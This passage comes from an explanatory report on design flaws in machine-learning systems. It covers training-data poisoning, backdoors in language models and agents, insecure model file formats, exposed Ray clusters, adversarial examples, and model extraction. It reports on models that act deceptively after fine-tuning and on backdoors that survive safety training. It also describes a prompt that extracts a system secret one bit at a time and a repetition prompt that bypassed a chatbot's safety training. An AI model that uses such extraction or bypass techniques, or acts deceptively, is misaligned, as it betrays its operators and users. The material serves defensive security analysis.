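In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this way of measuring in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned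 document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The model would write normally until the phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

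The study has important limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters. The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German.

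A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that operate a computer by typing commands, with a backdoor that made them download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily appear in an ordinary request. They poisoned the first stage of training, then put the models through the usual later stages with clean data.

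The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. But 250 poisoned documents had no effect in any of five runs across three model sizes.

This result limits the 2025 finding but doesn't refute it, because the behaviour and the training were both different. It also doesn't show that harder backdoors need a fixed percentage. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of increasing size, each trained on more text than the last. These figures, each from a single run, fit neither the 2025 finding nor a fixed percentage.

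Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that they were. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions rather than commands, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their smallest and largest models both shifted by about 19 percentage points towards the favoured company. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and planting an opinion is very different from planting a command, so both results may be right.

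Percentages still matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ of its training data grew. The loss of quality approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows, even if an attacker who wants one hidden behaviour may not.

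### How much of the data does an attacker control?

McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and to what extent. A fixed count changes how a designer should read the answer. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $f$ of a dataset of $D$ documents, and a backdoor needs $k$ poisoned documents however large the dataset is. The attack becomes possible when

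$$fD \ge k, \quad\text{or}\quad D \ge \frac{k}{f}.$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents ($k$) and the attacker controls 0.01% of the dataset ($f$), the attack becomes possible once the dataset contains 2.5 million documents, which is small for a language model. A designer who believed that poison had to reach 0.1% of the data would have dismissed this attacker regardless of the dataset's size.

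Adding more data from the same open sources increases the risk of poisoning, because it gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned documents without diluting the effect of those already there. Even a good filter may let too many through. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it has to remove more than 97.5% of them to leave fewer than 250.

The designer should not treat 250 documents as a safety limit, since the number comes from one simple attack. Documents are also an awkward unit because, as Anthropic notes in its account of the study, an attacker guaranteed one page in the training set could make that page longer. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their data into the training set at all.

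Graf and colleagues estimated that difficulty for comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many language models learn from. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived an openly published set of filters. Multiplying the three gives

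$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comment sections, however, so an attacker who could pick them out in advance would need to post only about 6,500 comments. Automated software could do that if the sites let it.

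The comparison with the 2025 experiment is loose because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

Some people are already openly trying to poison models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a service that has supplied poisoned text to crawlers since December 2025, and Miasma, a crawler trap that followed in March 2026. In the online discussions it examined, people asserted in 11 threads that such output gets past training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

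For a smaller system, the altered share of the whole dataset can understate the danger. Suppose the mushroom site's collection has 200,000 photographs, of which 400 show death caps. A stranger who relabels 300 of those has altered 0.15% of the collection but 75% of the model's examples of death caps. The site's designers should measure how much of each species' data one contributor can change, especially for poisonous species.

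### Labels, filters, metadata and splits

An attacker who can influence the labels doesn't have to supply the photographs or text. Under `data:6:supervisor`, McGraw and colleagues imagine someone who labels satellite pictures and counts every tank as two. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. The usual control is to have two people label each item separately and to investigate disagreements. This roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it won't catch two people working together, one person with two accounts, or an honest mistake that both labellers make, such as taking a young death cap for an edible species.

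An attacker who knows a filter's rules can also write text that passes it. Developers of open models often publish their filters, so anyone can test a draft against them and revise it until it passes. Keeping the filters secret would make this harder, but would also stop outside researchers from finding their mistakes. Secrecy would do little against poison that reads like normal writing. Many of the documents that Hu and colleagues planted were plain technical prose, such as notes describing a software change, and these worked better than imitation conversations that a filter could have recognised by their format.

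Another way to clean text is to have a language model rewrite each document before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions kept their meaning. Rewriting requires running a model over the whole dataset and may introduce that model's own errors.

Metadata can mislead a model when it happens to correlate with the right answer, as it did for the model that used camera data to distinguish cats from dogs. Engineers can delete the metadata before training, but the mushroom site would then lose the date and place of each photograph, which help to identify a mushroom. Deleting metadata also leaves any misleading clues in the picture itself. McGraw and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Testing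 it on pictures of wolves without snow would have exposed the problem, but testers would have needed to suspect that snow mattered.

The way data is split into training, validation and test sets can also be a flaw. Suppose the mushroom site assigns each photograph to a set according to its file name. A contributor who works out the rule can mislabel new photographs of death caps and name the files so that nearly all of them go into the training set and hardly any into the test set. The overall score will stay high because the test barely covers death caps. McGraw and colleagues call this `assembly:7:adversarial partitions`.

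The designers can prevent it by waiting until collection has finished and then splitting the photographs with a random number generator that outsiders cannot predict or influence. They should also check that every species appears in each set. This takes little work, though the team needs to record the split so that others can repeat the evaluation. A random split will still put false labels in both the training and test sets. To detect those, the site needs a separate test set of photographs taken and labelled by experts, which takes time and money.

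Even a perfect test set may miss a backdoor, because it probably won't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that scored 58.5% on standard tests of general ability after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Controls on where data come from

The remaining controls apply to a whole dataset.

| Control | What it does | Cost | What it fails to stop |
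|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Shows who supplied each item and whether anyone has altered it since | Every supplier has to keep records and protect a signing key | False data from a supplier who signs them |
| Version control | Shows what changed between versions and lets the team restore an older one | Storage, people to review the changes, and retraining after a rollback | Poison in the first version, or a change that nobody questions |
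| Outlier checks | Flag items that look unlike the rest | Staff time, and the loss of rare but genuine examples | Poison that resembles ordinary data, or is common enough to look normal |
| Restricted sources | Limit who can add or edit data | Less data, with gaps in subjects and languages | Dishonest insiders, and attackers who break into an approved source |

Signed provenance is most useful for data that change hands several times. A digital signature lets the recipient confirm that a file is the one the signer approved, but the signer may have approved a bad file. A compromised maintainer could also give different versions of a dataset to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing a log of every address, caption and hash so users can check that they all received the same data. Few publishers on the open web sign their pages, so a team that required signatures would have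 to give up most of the text used to train language models.

A developer who needs text from the open web can still use weaker evidence of where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find new contributions. Each of these measures would discard some good writing along with the poisoned text. None would stop an attacker who owns the whole page, for example by buying its domain after it lapsed.

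Outlier checks need care because unusual examples are often the valuable ones. On the mushroom site, a check that deletes unusual photographs may delete the few good pictures of a rare poisonous species. It may also keep 300 relabelled photographs of death caps, because they look like ordinary mushroom photographs and carry a common label. It would be safer to send flagged photographs to an expert, who would also review every changed label on a poisonous species, whether or not the software flags it.

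Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *SecMLOps* making such trade-offs explicit by weighing each security measure against its effect on the system's performance. The choice is fairly easy for the mushroom site, because a mistake could kill someone and a few experts can check the poisonous species. A company training a foundation model (a large model that others build on) can't have people read billions of pages. Hu and colleagues conclude that such a company can't guarantee clean data, and think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

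## Which design flaws arise in training models and reusing other people's?

A model trained on clean data can still be insecure. Training can copy secrets into the model, and a team may have no way to tell whether someone interfered with the training. Most teams also start from someone else's model, so they inherit decisions they never saw.

### What a model keeps from its training data

If a hospital trains a model on carefully guarded patient records and then offers the model to the public, the database's access controls do not cover whatever the model has memorised. Training adjusts a model to predict its examples well, and it can predict something arbitrary, such as a patient's phone number, only by storing it.

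Outsiders can sometimes extract such details through ordinary use. McGraw told Farrow that one way was to enter the word "poem" a thousand times, which made a chatbot bypass its safety training and revert to plain text prediction. In 2023, researchers used a similar prompt on ChatGPT and recovered real people's contact details.

One alternative is to leave confidential documents out of the training data and let the model look them up when needed. This makes access easier to control, because the database can check each user's permissions and delete a document on request. However, *Risks, Causes, and Mitigations of Widespread Deployments of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) warns that the lookup database can also expose private data, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies the main danger as a lookup that bypasses document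 permissions or mixes up different customers' information.

Data are much harder to delete once a model has been trained on them. Under `raw:4:legal`, McGraw and colleagues point out that privacy law may require a company to delete someone's data, but that the only sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which is often too expensive. The problem is worse for the spam filter if each night's training starts from the previous night's filter, because a customer's mail can then go on influencing the filter for years after the company has erased the messages. Starting from the public model each night instead ends that influence once the messages leave the training data.

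Differential privacy limits what a model can keep about any one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding one record can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely, so an attacker who studies the model learns very little about whether the record was in the training data. With $\varepsilon = 5$, it can make an outcome up to 148 times as likely, which is almost no protection. Duplicates also weaken the guarantee. If the same confidential letter appears in 20 messages, the guarantee for the letter is $20\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$, so engineers should remove duplicates before training.

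The training program limits how far any one example can move the parameters, then adds random noise to each adjustment. This makes the model less accurate, usually most on rare cases. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but on the mushroom site the rare cases include some of the poisonous species.

### Training runs that nobody can check

An insider can damage a model without touching the data by changing its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. These include how large each adjustment to the model is and how many times the program goes through the examples. Changing just one can make the model worse without causing an error message.

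In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, mentions the case but demonstrates an attack that works from outside the company. Machine learning programs rely on many packages of other people's code. Most are written in Python, where an imported package shares memory with the program that imports it and can change that program's variables. The paper's simplest example is a package that quietly sets the value of pi in PyTorch, a machine learning framework, to 3.0. Every later calculation that uses PyTorch's pi then gets the wrong value, regardless of the order in which the programmer imported the packages.

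An attacker could use the same method on a privacy setting. Suppose a hospital trains with differential privacy, and a compromised package sets the noise to zero. The training run finishes normally, and the test score probably improves, since noise reduces accuracy. The hospital then releases a model that has memorised its patients' records.

Ordinary security tools look for suspicious activity such as opening files or contacting a strange server, and this attack needs neither. There are also many packages to worry about. Gao and colleagues counted 305 dependencies for Hugging Face's transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a common package for fetching web pages. Pinning every package to a known version would keep out a later malicious update, though not a version that was already malicious when the team chose it. The training program could also record the settings it actually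 used, and a separate program with fewer dependencies could compare them with the configuration file.

If a team can't repeat a training run, it can't rule out sabotage when the resulting model performs badly. Suppose the mushroom site's new model is worse at recognising death caps than last month's. The cause could be tampering or bad luck. Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples, so two runs can give different models even if nobody tampers with them. Even with the same random numbers, processors working in parallel may add figures in a different order, and rounding can make $(a + b) + c$ slightly different from $a + (b + c)$.

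This is the security problem behind `alg:2:reproducibility`. A small team can deal with most of it by recording the data, code, settings and random seed for each run. The problem is much worse for a large model because training is so expensive. In the 2024 interview, McGraw put the price of training GPT-4 at $63 million, nearly all of it for computing, and said nobody could afford to build two such models just to compare them. A developer can still save the model at regular intervals and repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training between two saved copies. This costs far less than a full run, but it may miss tampering in the stretches the developer doesn't repeat.

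Evaluation should catch a bad model before anyone uses it, but it can't do so properly if the test examples also appear in the training data. Suppose a model gets a fraction $a$ of new examples right, and a fraction $c$ of the test set consists of examples it has memorised perfectly. Its measured accuracy is

$$m = c + (1 - c)a.$$

If $a$ is 80% and a quarter of the test set has leaked, the model scores 85%. A site that requires 84% would release it.

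Training and test data often overlap by accident. Visitors to the mushroom site may upload five photographs of the same mushroom, and a random split will then put some in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then classify the test photographs correctly by recognising the patch of moss behind the mushroom. The designers should keep all the photographs of one mushroom in the same set. A language model's test questions may be on the public web and end up in its training text.

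Overlap can also hide a security weakness. Suppose a company tests whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests by using a published list of them, and the same list was in the training data. Even with a perfect score, the chatbot may refuse only those particular sentences, so an attacker could get past it by rewording one.

### Model files that run code

After training, engineers save the model to a file so that other programs can load it. For years, they usually did this with pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction can fetch a function by name, and another can call it with whatever values the file contains.

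Pickle can run code while loading a file because some objects can only be rebuilt that way. An attacker can use this to pass a command to the operating system, such as one that copies the victim's passwords. The command runs as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model is used. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickles they don't trust. Because pickle is designed to work this way, no patch can make an ordinary pickle from a stranger safe.

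Attackers do use this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring that found 91 malicious models in three months on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on the site and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Those issues include many warnings about files that could run code but may be harmless.

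The obvious remedy is a file format that holds only data. Several such formats exist, and they differ in how much of the model they can store.

| Format | What the file contains | What happens when someone loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | The file can run any code, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The model's calculations and parameters | The file can run harmful operations, by design |
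| PyTorch, weights only | A pickle limited to parameters and simple values | A restricted loader rejects other objects |
| safetensors | Parameters and a short description of their layout | The loader reads the numbers |
| `.keras` | A text description of the model, with its parameters | The loader builds the parts that the description names |
| Skops | A text description of the model, with its parameters | The loader asks the user to approve unfamiliar types |
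| ONNX | Parameters and a series of operations from a fixed list | The program can run only those operations, unless someone adds others |

The weights-only and safetensors formats greatly reduce the risk, but they leave out the code that defines the model. The user may copy that code from the same stranger who supplied the parameters. In Hugging Face's software, the `trust_remote_code` setting downloads and runs this code. Gao and colleagues note that programmers often leave the setting permanently on, which exposes them again to the risk they faced with pickle.

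Even restricted loaders have bugs. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code on older versions even in weights-only mode. They had already fixed the problem in version 2.6, which also made weights-only loading the default.

The `.keras` and Skops formats are designed to store a complete model without letting it run arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in Keras and three in Skops. Each let an attacker run arbitrary code through a model file.

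A `.keras` file names the layers that make up a model, and the loader imports each layer by name. In the first Keras attack, the researchers gave the name of a Python function that runs commands, and the loader called it as though it were a layer. Keras's developers responded by restricting imports to a short list of approved modules. The second attack got past that restriction using a function inside Keras that switches off its "safe mode". The third used an older file format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting.

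The Skops loader checked one part of a file's description and acted on another, so an attacker could write a harmless name where the user would see it and put the dangerous instruction elsewhere. The third Skops vulnerability was in a tool for writing model descriptions, which switched to a pickle-based loader without warning if the file wasn't in the expected format.

The developers fixed all six. But Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, and wrote that "models are code". That description seems right for any format that can describe arbitrary models. If a file can specify which functions to run, its safety depends on the loader checking every one, and storing the function names as text instead of pickle instructions doesn't change that.

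Hugging Face scans uploaded models, so the team uploaded its six attacks, with permission, several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public. The site labelled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth had no final label because one scanner never finished checking it. The two "Safe" labels arose because none of the scanners supported Skops files. One scanner recognised a malicious pickle with a `.pkl` extension but missed the same file with a `.skops` extension. The scanners also flagged a harmless Keras model as "Unsafe" because it contained a type of layer that can hold code.

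A scanner is still worth having because it catches familiar attacks with little effort, but people may rely too much on the label. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners short programs for loading a shared Keras model. The share who worried that the file might run harmful code fell from 83% with safe mode off to 15% with it on, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The sample was small, but the change was too large to attribute to chance.

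A design can protect a team even when a scanner misses malicious code in a model file. The team could open a stranger's model on an isolated machine that has no passwords or network connection, then save its parameters as safetensors. Other machines would load only the new file, along with code the team had reviewed. The team should also identify the model by a hash of its contents instead of its name, because Gao and colleagues describe attackers registering names that once belonged to legitimate models. Similarly, others could buy the expired domains that image datasets link to.

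### Training clusters built for trusted networks

Large models need many machines, and Ray is a popular open-source framework for dividing Python work among them. For most of its history, Ray ran the jobs users sent to a cluster without authenticating the sender. Its documentation told users to keep clusters on a network where they trusted everyone, but anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could run commands on it.

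In 2023 several security researchers reported Ray's lack of authentication as a vulnerability, now listed as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four other problems they had reported but disputed this one. It said that leaving out authentication was a long-standing design decision, in line with its published advice on deployment, though it planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

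In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign, which it called ShadowRay, that had been attacking the exposed clusters since at least September 2023. The attackers used the victims' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency and collected passwords and access keys from the machines. They could also have altered models during training. Some security scanners gave no warning, because Anyscale disputed that the missing authentication was a vulnerability.

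Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from the internet. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which hijacked clusters attacked other clusters. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed online, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The same month, Ray 2.52 introduced token authentication, which requires users to send a secret string with their requests. It was optional at first, so administrators who upgraded without turning it on got no extra protection from it.

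Anyscale had a reasonable argument. Ray is meant to run whatever code its users submit, so malicious jobs can't be distinguished from legitimate ones by inspecting the code. A company that followed the documentation would have kept strangers out, and authentication wouldn't stop a malicious employee with a valid token.

But the design relied on every administrator reading the advice and applying it correctly. An engineer who briefly opened a port to look at the dashboard could give strangers control of the whole cluster. Even on a private network, a malicious web page could send jobs to Ray through a developer's browser, which was already inside the trusted network. Version 2.52 also fixed this vulnerability.

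Ray had a design flaw, whether or not Anyscale was right to reject the word "vulnerability", because it was insecure wherever its designers' assumption about the network was false. A weakness analysis would reveal the flaw fairly easily, since the assumption was in Ray's documentation.

### Behaviour inherited from a pretrained model

A team may load a model's files safely on a well-protected cluster and still receive a model with hidden behaviour, because a backdoor can be in the parameters themselves, which safetensors stores unchanged.

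Many products depend on the same few foundation models, so a hidden behaviour in one model can spread widely. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. An attacker who compromises one popular model might therefore reach thousands of products from unrelated makers.

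Teams usually fine-tune a foundation model before using it, but this may not remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning changes parameters in response to mistakes on the fine-tuning examples. If the backdoor's trigger never appears in those examples, the backdoor causes no mistakes for fine-tuning to correct. The backdoor may still weaken, because the parameters that support it also affect other behavior and can change when fine-tuning corrects that behavior.

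Experiments differ on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors that survived several kinds of safety training and were most persistent in their largest models. Hu and colleagues' backdoor also survived later training, while Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

Planted opinions seem easier to reduce, since instruction tuning removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. This may be because opinions come up in many ordinary conversations, so later training has more chances to change them.

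The results suggest that a team should not count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, though they don't show that backdoors always survive it.

Testing for an unknown trigger is not an easy substitute. If a trigger can be any sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^4$ possible triggers, or about six quintillion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take almost 200,000 years. A tester can do better by guessing likely triggers, such as company names and dates, but can't know when they have tried enough.

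Hidden behaviour can also pass between models through harmless-looking data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, even though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when both models shared a base model. A team that trains on another model's outputs should therefore find out which base model that model was built from, because reading the outputs may not reveal the hidden behaviour.

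Fine-tuning can add problems as well as fail to remove them. *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. They did so inconsistently, so a short test could easily have missed the behavior.

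A team has reason to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the original model passed them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* rates the risk of a fine-tuned specialist model as medium to high, above that of a public chatbot with no access to tools, because of private fine-tuning data and the loss of earlier safety training. It recommends new safety tests, privacy tests and version control.

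The safest approach is to assume that some hidden behaviour remains and to limit the damage it could do. If a separate program checks every message for known malicious links, regardless of how the spam filter classifies it, a backdoor in the filter is much less useful to a spammer. However, the separate program won't recognise new malicious links, and it is one more component for the company to maintain.

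### The Berryville Institute's analysis of language models

A company that rents a foundation model from a vendor can't inspect how it was trained. The Berryville Institute made this its main concern in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in January 2024. McGraw wrote it with Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett.

The new list has 81 risks. The authors picked out ten as the most important:

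1. Recursive pollution: models learn from the errors of earlier models.
2. Data debt: datasets too large for anyone to check pass their mistakes on to the model.
3. Improper use: people apply a model to work that doesn't suit it.
4. Black box opacity: users can't see how the vendor built the model.
5. Prompt manipulation: someone words an input so as to change how the model behaves.
6. Poison in the data.
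7. Reproducibility economics: training costs too much for others to repeat it.
8. Data ownership: the training data may belong to people who never agreed to their use.
9. Model trustworthiness: the same question may get different answers, some of them wrong.
10. Encoding integrity: converting text into numbers may distort what the model learns.

Adversarial examples headed the 2020 list but are not named on the new one, although prompt manipulation partly overlaps with them. Most of the new list concerns data or the inability to inspect a model, which fits the institute's view of data better than the 2020 ranking did.

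Of the 81 risks, 23 are in what the report calls the black box, the parts of a foundation model that its users cannot inspect. McGraw explained in Decipher's *Q&A* that four of the nine components in the 2020 diagram were now inside it. The vendor now chooses the training data, divides it, trains the model and decides when it is good enough. "You're going to just go along with whatever risk decisions they made," McGraw said.

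In the spam filter, the team could find the false clicks and redesign how the company gathered labels. With a rented model, it can record that the training data may be poisoned, but it can't check this or apply a control at the source. It can ask the vendor, choose another vendor, or limit what the model may do. According to the report's summary, reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), users have no useful measurements for making that choice.

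The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning concluded that governments should regulate foundation models. In its press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), it argued for regulating how companies build the models before regulating how people use them. Its report, quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), calls it "folly" to control use without controlling design. The report includes a suggestion to regulators for each of the 23 risks. McGraw compared the general idea to the label on a can of food. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he asked that vendors at least list what they had taken from the internet.

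The law has since moved some way towards this. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European Union market have had to publish a summary of its training content. They have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply since August 2026. Its template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and, for text gathered from the web, the top 10% of domains by volume. The companies must also give technical information to businesses that build on their models. California has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data since January 2026.

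Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators covering a model's training, the model itself and its use, according to *Risks in large language models*, guidance from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had made the questions harder, so the fall doesn't prove companies had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, which suggests a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to. Training data remained among the subjects companies said least about.

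Even full compliance with the European rules would leave much of the black box hidden. A list of the largest domains omits the small, forgotten ones that an attacker can buy cheaply. Naming Wikipedia as a source doesn't reveal whether a snapshot contained a malicious edit. McGraw told Farrow that knowing where the data came from would not explain how a model works.

A detailed list of a vendor's sources could show attackers where to plant poisoned data, though they can already guess that most language models learn from Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Disclosure can also help defenders. Carlini and colleagues used a public index to find the lapsed domains and warn the datasets' owners.

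The institute's strongest point is that a customer can restrict a rented model's access to files and payments, but only the vendor can examine the training data, repeat part of a training run or check for overlap with the test set. A summary of the data sources helps the customer ask better questions, but finding out whether the vendor did any of this work would need an auditor with access to the vendor's systems.

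## Which design flaws arise when a model is deployed?

A company that rents a model still decides who may send it inputs and what happens to its outputs. Many flaws in deployed systems come from those two decisions.

### Inputs built to fool a model

An adversarial example can fool a model through changes too small for a person to notice, because a model adds up evidence from a great many numbers at once. Take a simple image classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is

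$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

which the attacker gets by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 1% of the brightness range moves the score by about 15, which could easily turn a death cap into a field mushroom. Real image models are more complicated, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that they behave enough like this one for the same method to work.

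Some attacks are much cruder. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, mentions clothing that makes a vision system classify pedestrians as vehicles, and objects that a model misidentifies because someone has stuck the wrong label on them. In 2023, Reddit users faked excitement about Glorbo, a made-up World of Warcraft character, and an article-writing model produced a story about him. A limit on $\varepsilon$ doesn't describe this attack, because the posts were ordinary but false sentences.

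A reviewer can start by asking who supplies the input and who relies on the answer. On the mushroom site they are usually the same person, so a doctored photograph mostly misleads the visitor who submitted it. Customers of the spam filter, however, rely on its classification of messages written by spammers, who are their opponents.

There is no general defense against adversarial examples, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes as an open problem in computer vision after more than a decade of research. Training a model on altered inputs helps against similar alterations, but often makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Designers therefore have to plan for wrong answers. For instance, a car that reads a speed limit from a sign can compare it with a map, though the map may be out of date.

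### What the answers give away

The spam filter's confidence scores helped spammers tune their messages, because even a fall from 0.93 to 0.91 showed them a change was worth keeping.

Scores can also give away the model itself. A simple spam filter might calculate the probability $p$ that a message is spam from its features $x$ (say, how often each word appears), using weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

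$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the filter's unknown weights and constant. If the filter has 10,000 weights, 10,001 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial prediction services in 2016. Rounding the scores makes the equations less exact, and withholding the scores forces the attacker to search for the points where the verdict changes, which takes more queries.

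A large neural network is too complicated to solve this way, so an attacker collects its outputs and trains a second model to imitate them. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it may still be good enough to sell. It may also be good enough to practise attacks on, because an input that causes an error in one model often causes an error in another. A spammer with a copy can test thousands of drafts without querying the company's model. Query limits slow copying, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, and a large legitimate customer may send as many queries as an attacker.

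Even one-word answers can leak a secret. In nccdavid's example, a company uses a language model to judge whether jokes are funny, and its program lets through only "funny" or "unfunny". Instead of a joke, an attacker submits a request to answer "funny" if the model's hidden instructions begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. Each answer halves the possibilities, so the attacker needs five questions to identify one letter and a hundred to identify a 20-letter password. The model will sometimes answer wrongly, but the attacker can repeat the question. The company could block any reply that contains the password, but the attacker might then have the model encode it, so it is better to keep passwords out of the instructions.

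### Outputs that other components trust

Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that a correct prediction can still cause harm if the application treats it as trusted input.

Suppose the mushroom site adds a feature that reads handwritten labels in photographs and saves the text in its database. A visitor writes a database command on a card and uploads a photograph of it. The model transcribes the card accurately, the site pastes the text into its own command, and the database runs both. This is the same weakness that let a file name delete the photo folder. But a programmer who would check anything a visitor typed may not check the model's output, because it seems to come from inside the system. Drawing a trust boundary between the model and the database on the diagram would have prompted the programmer to ask whether the output needed checking.

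Small formatting errors can do damage too. nccdavid describes an application that writes tables with commas between the columns, where an attacker who gets the model to add one comma can shift the later values into the wrong columns. The usual remedy is an ordinary program that accepts only outputs of the expected form, such as a species from a fixed list. This keeps commands out of the database, but it doesn't catch a wrong answer in the right form, such as the site identifying a death cap as a "field mushroom".

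### Strangers' models on shared machines

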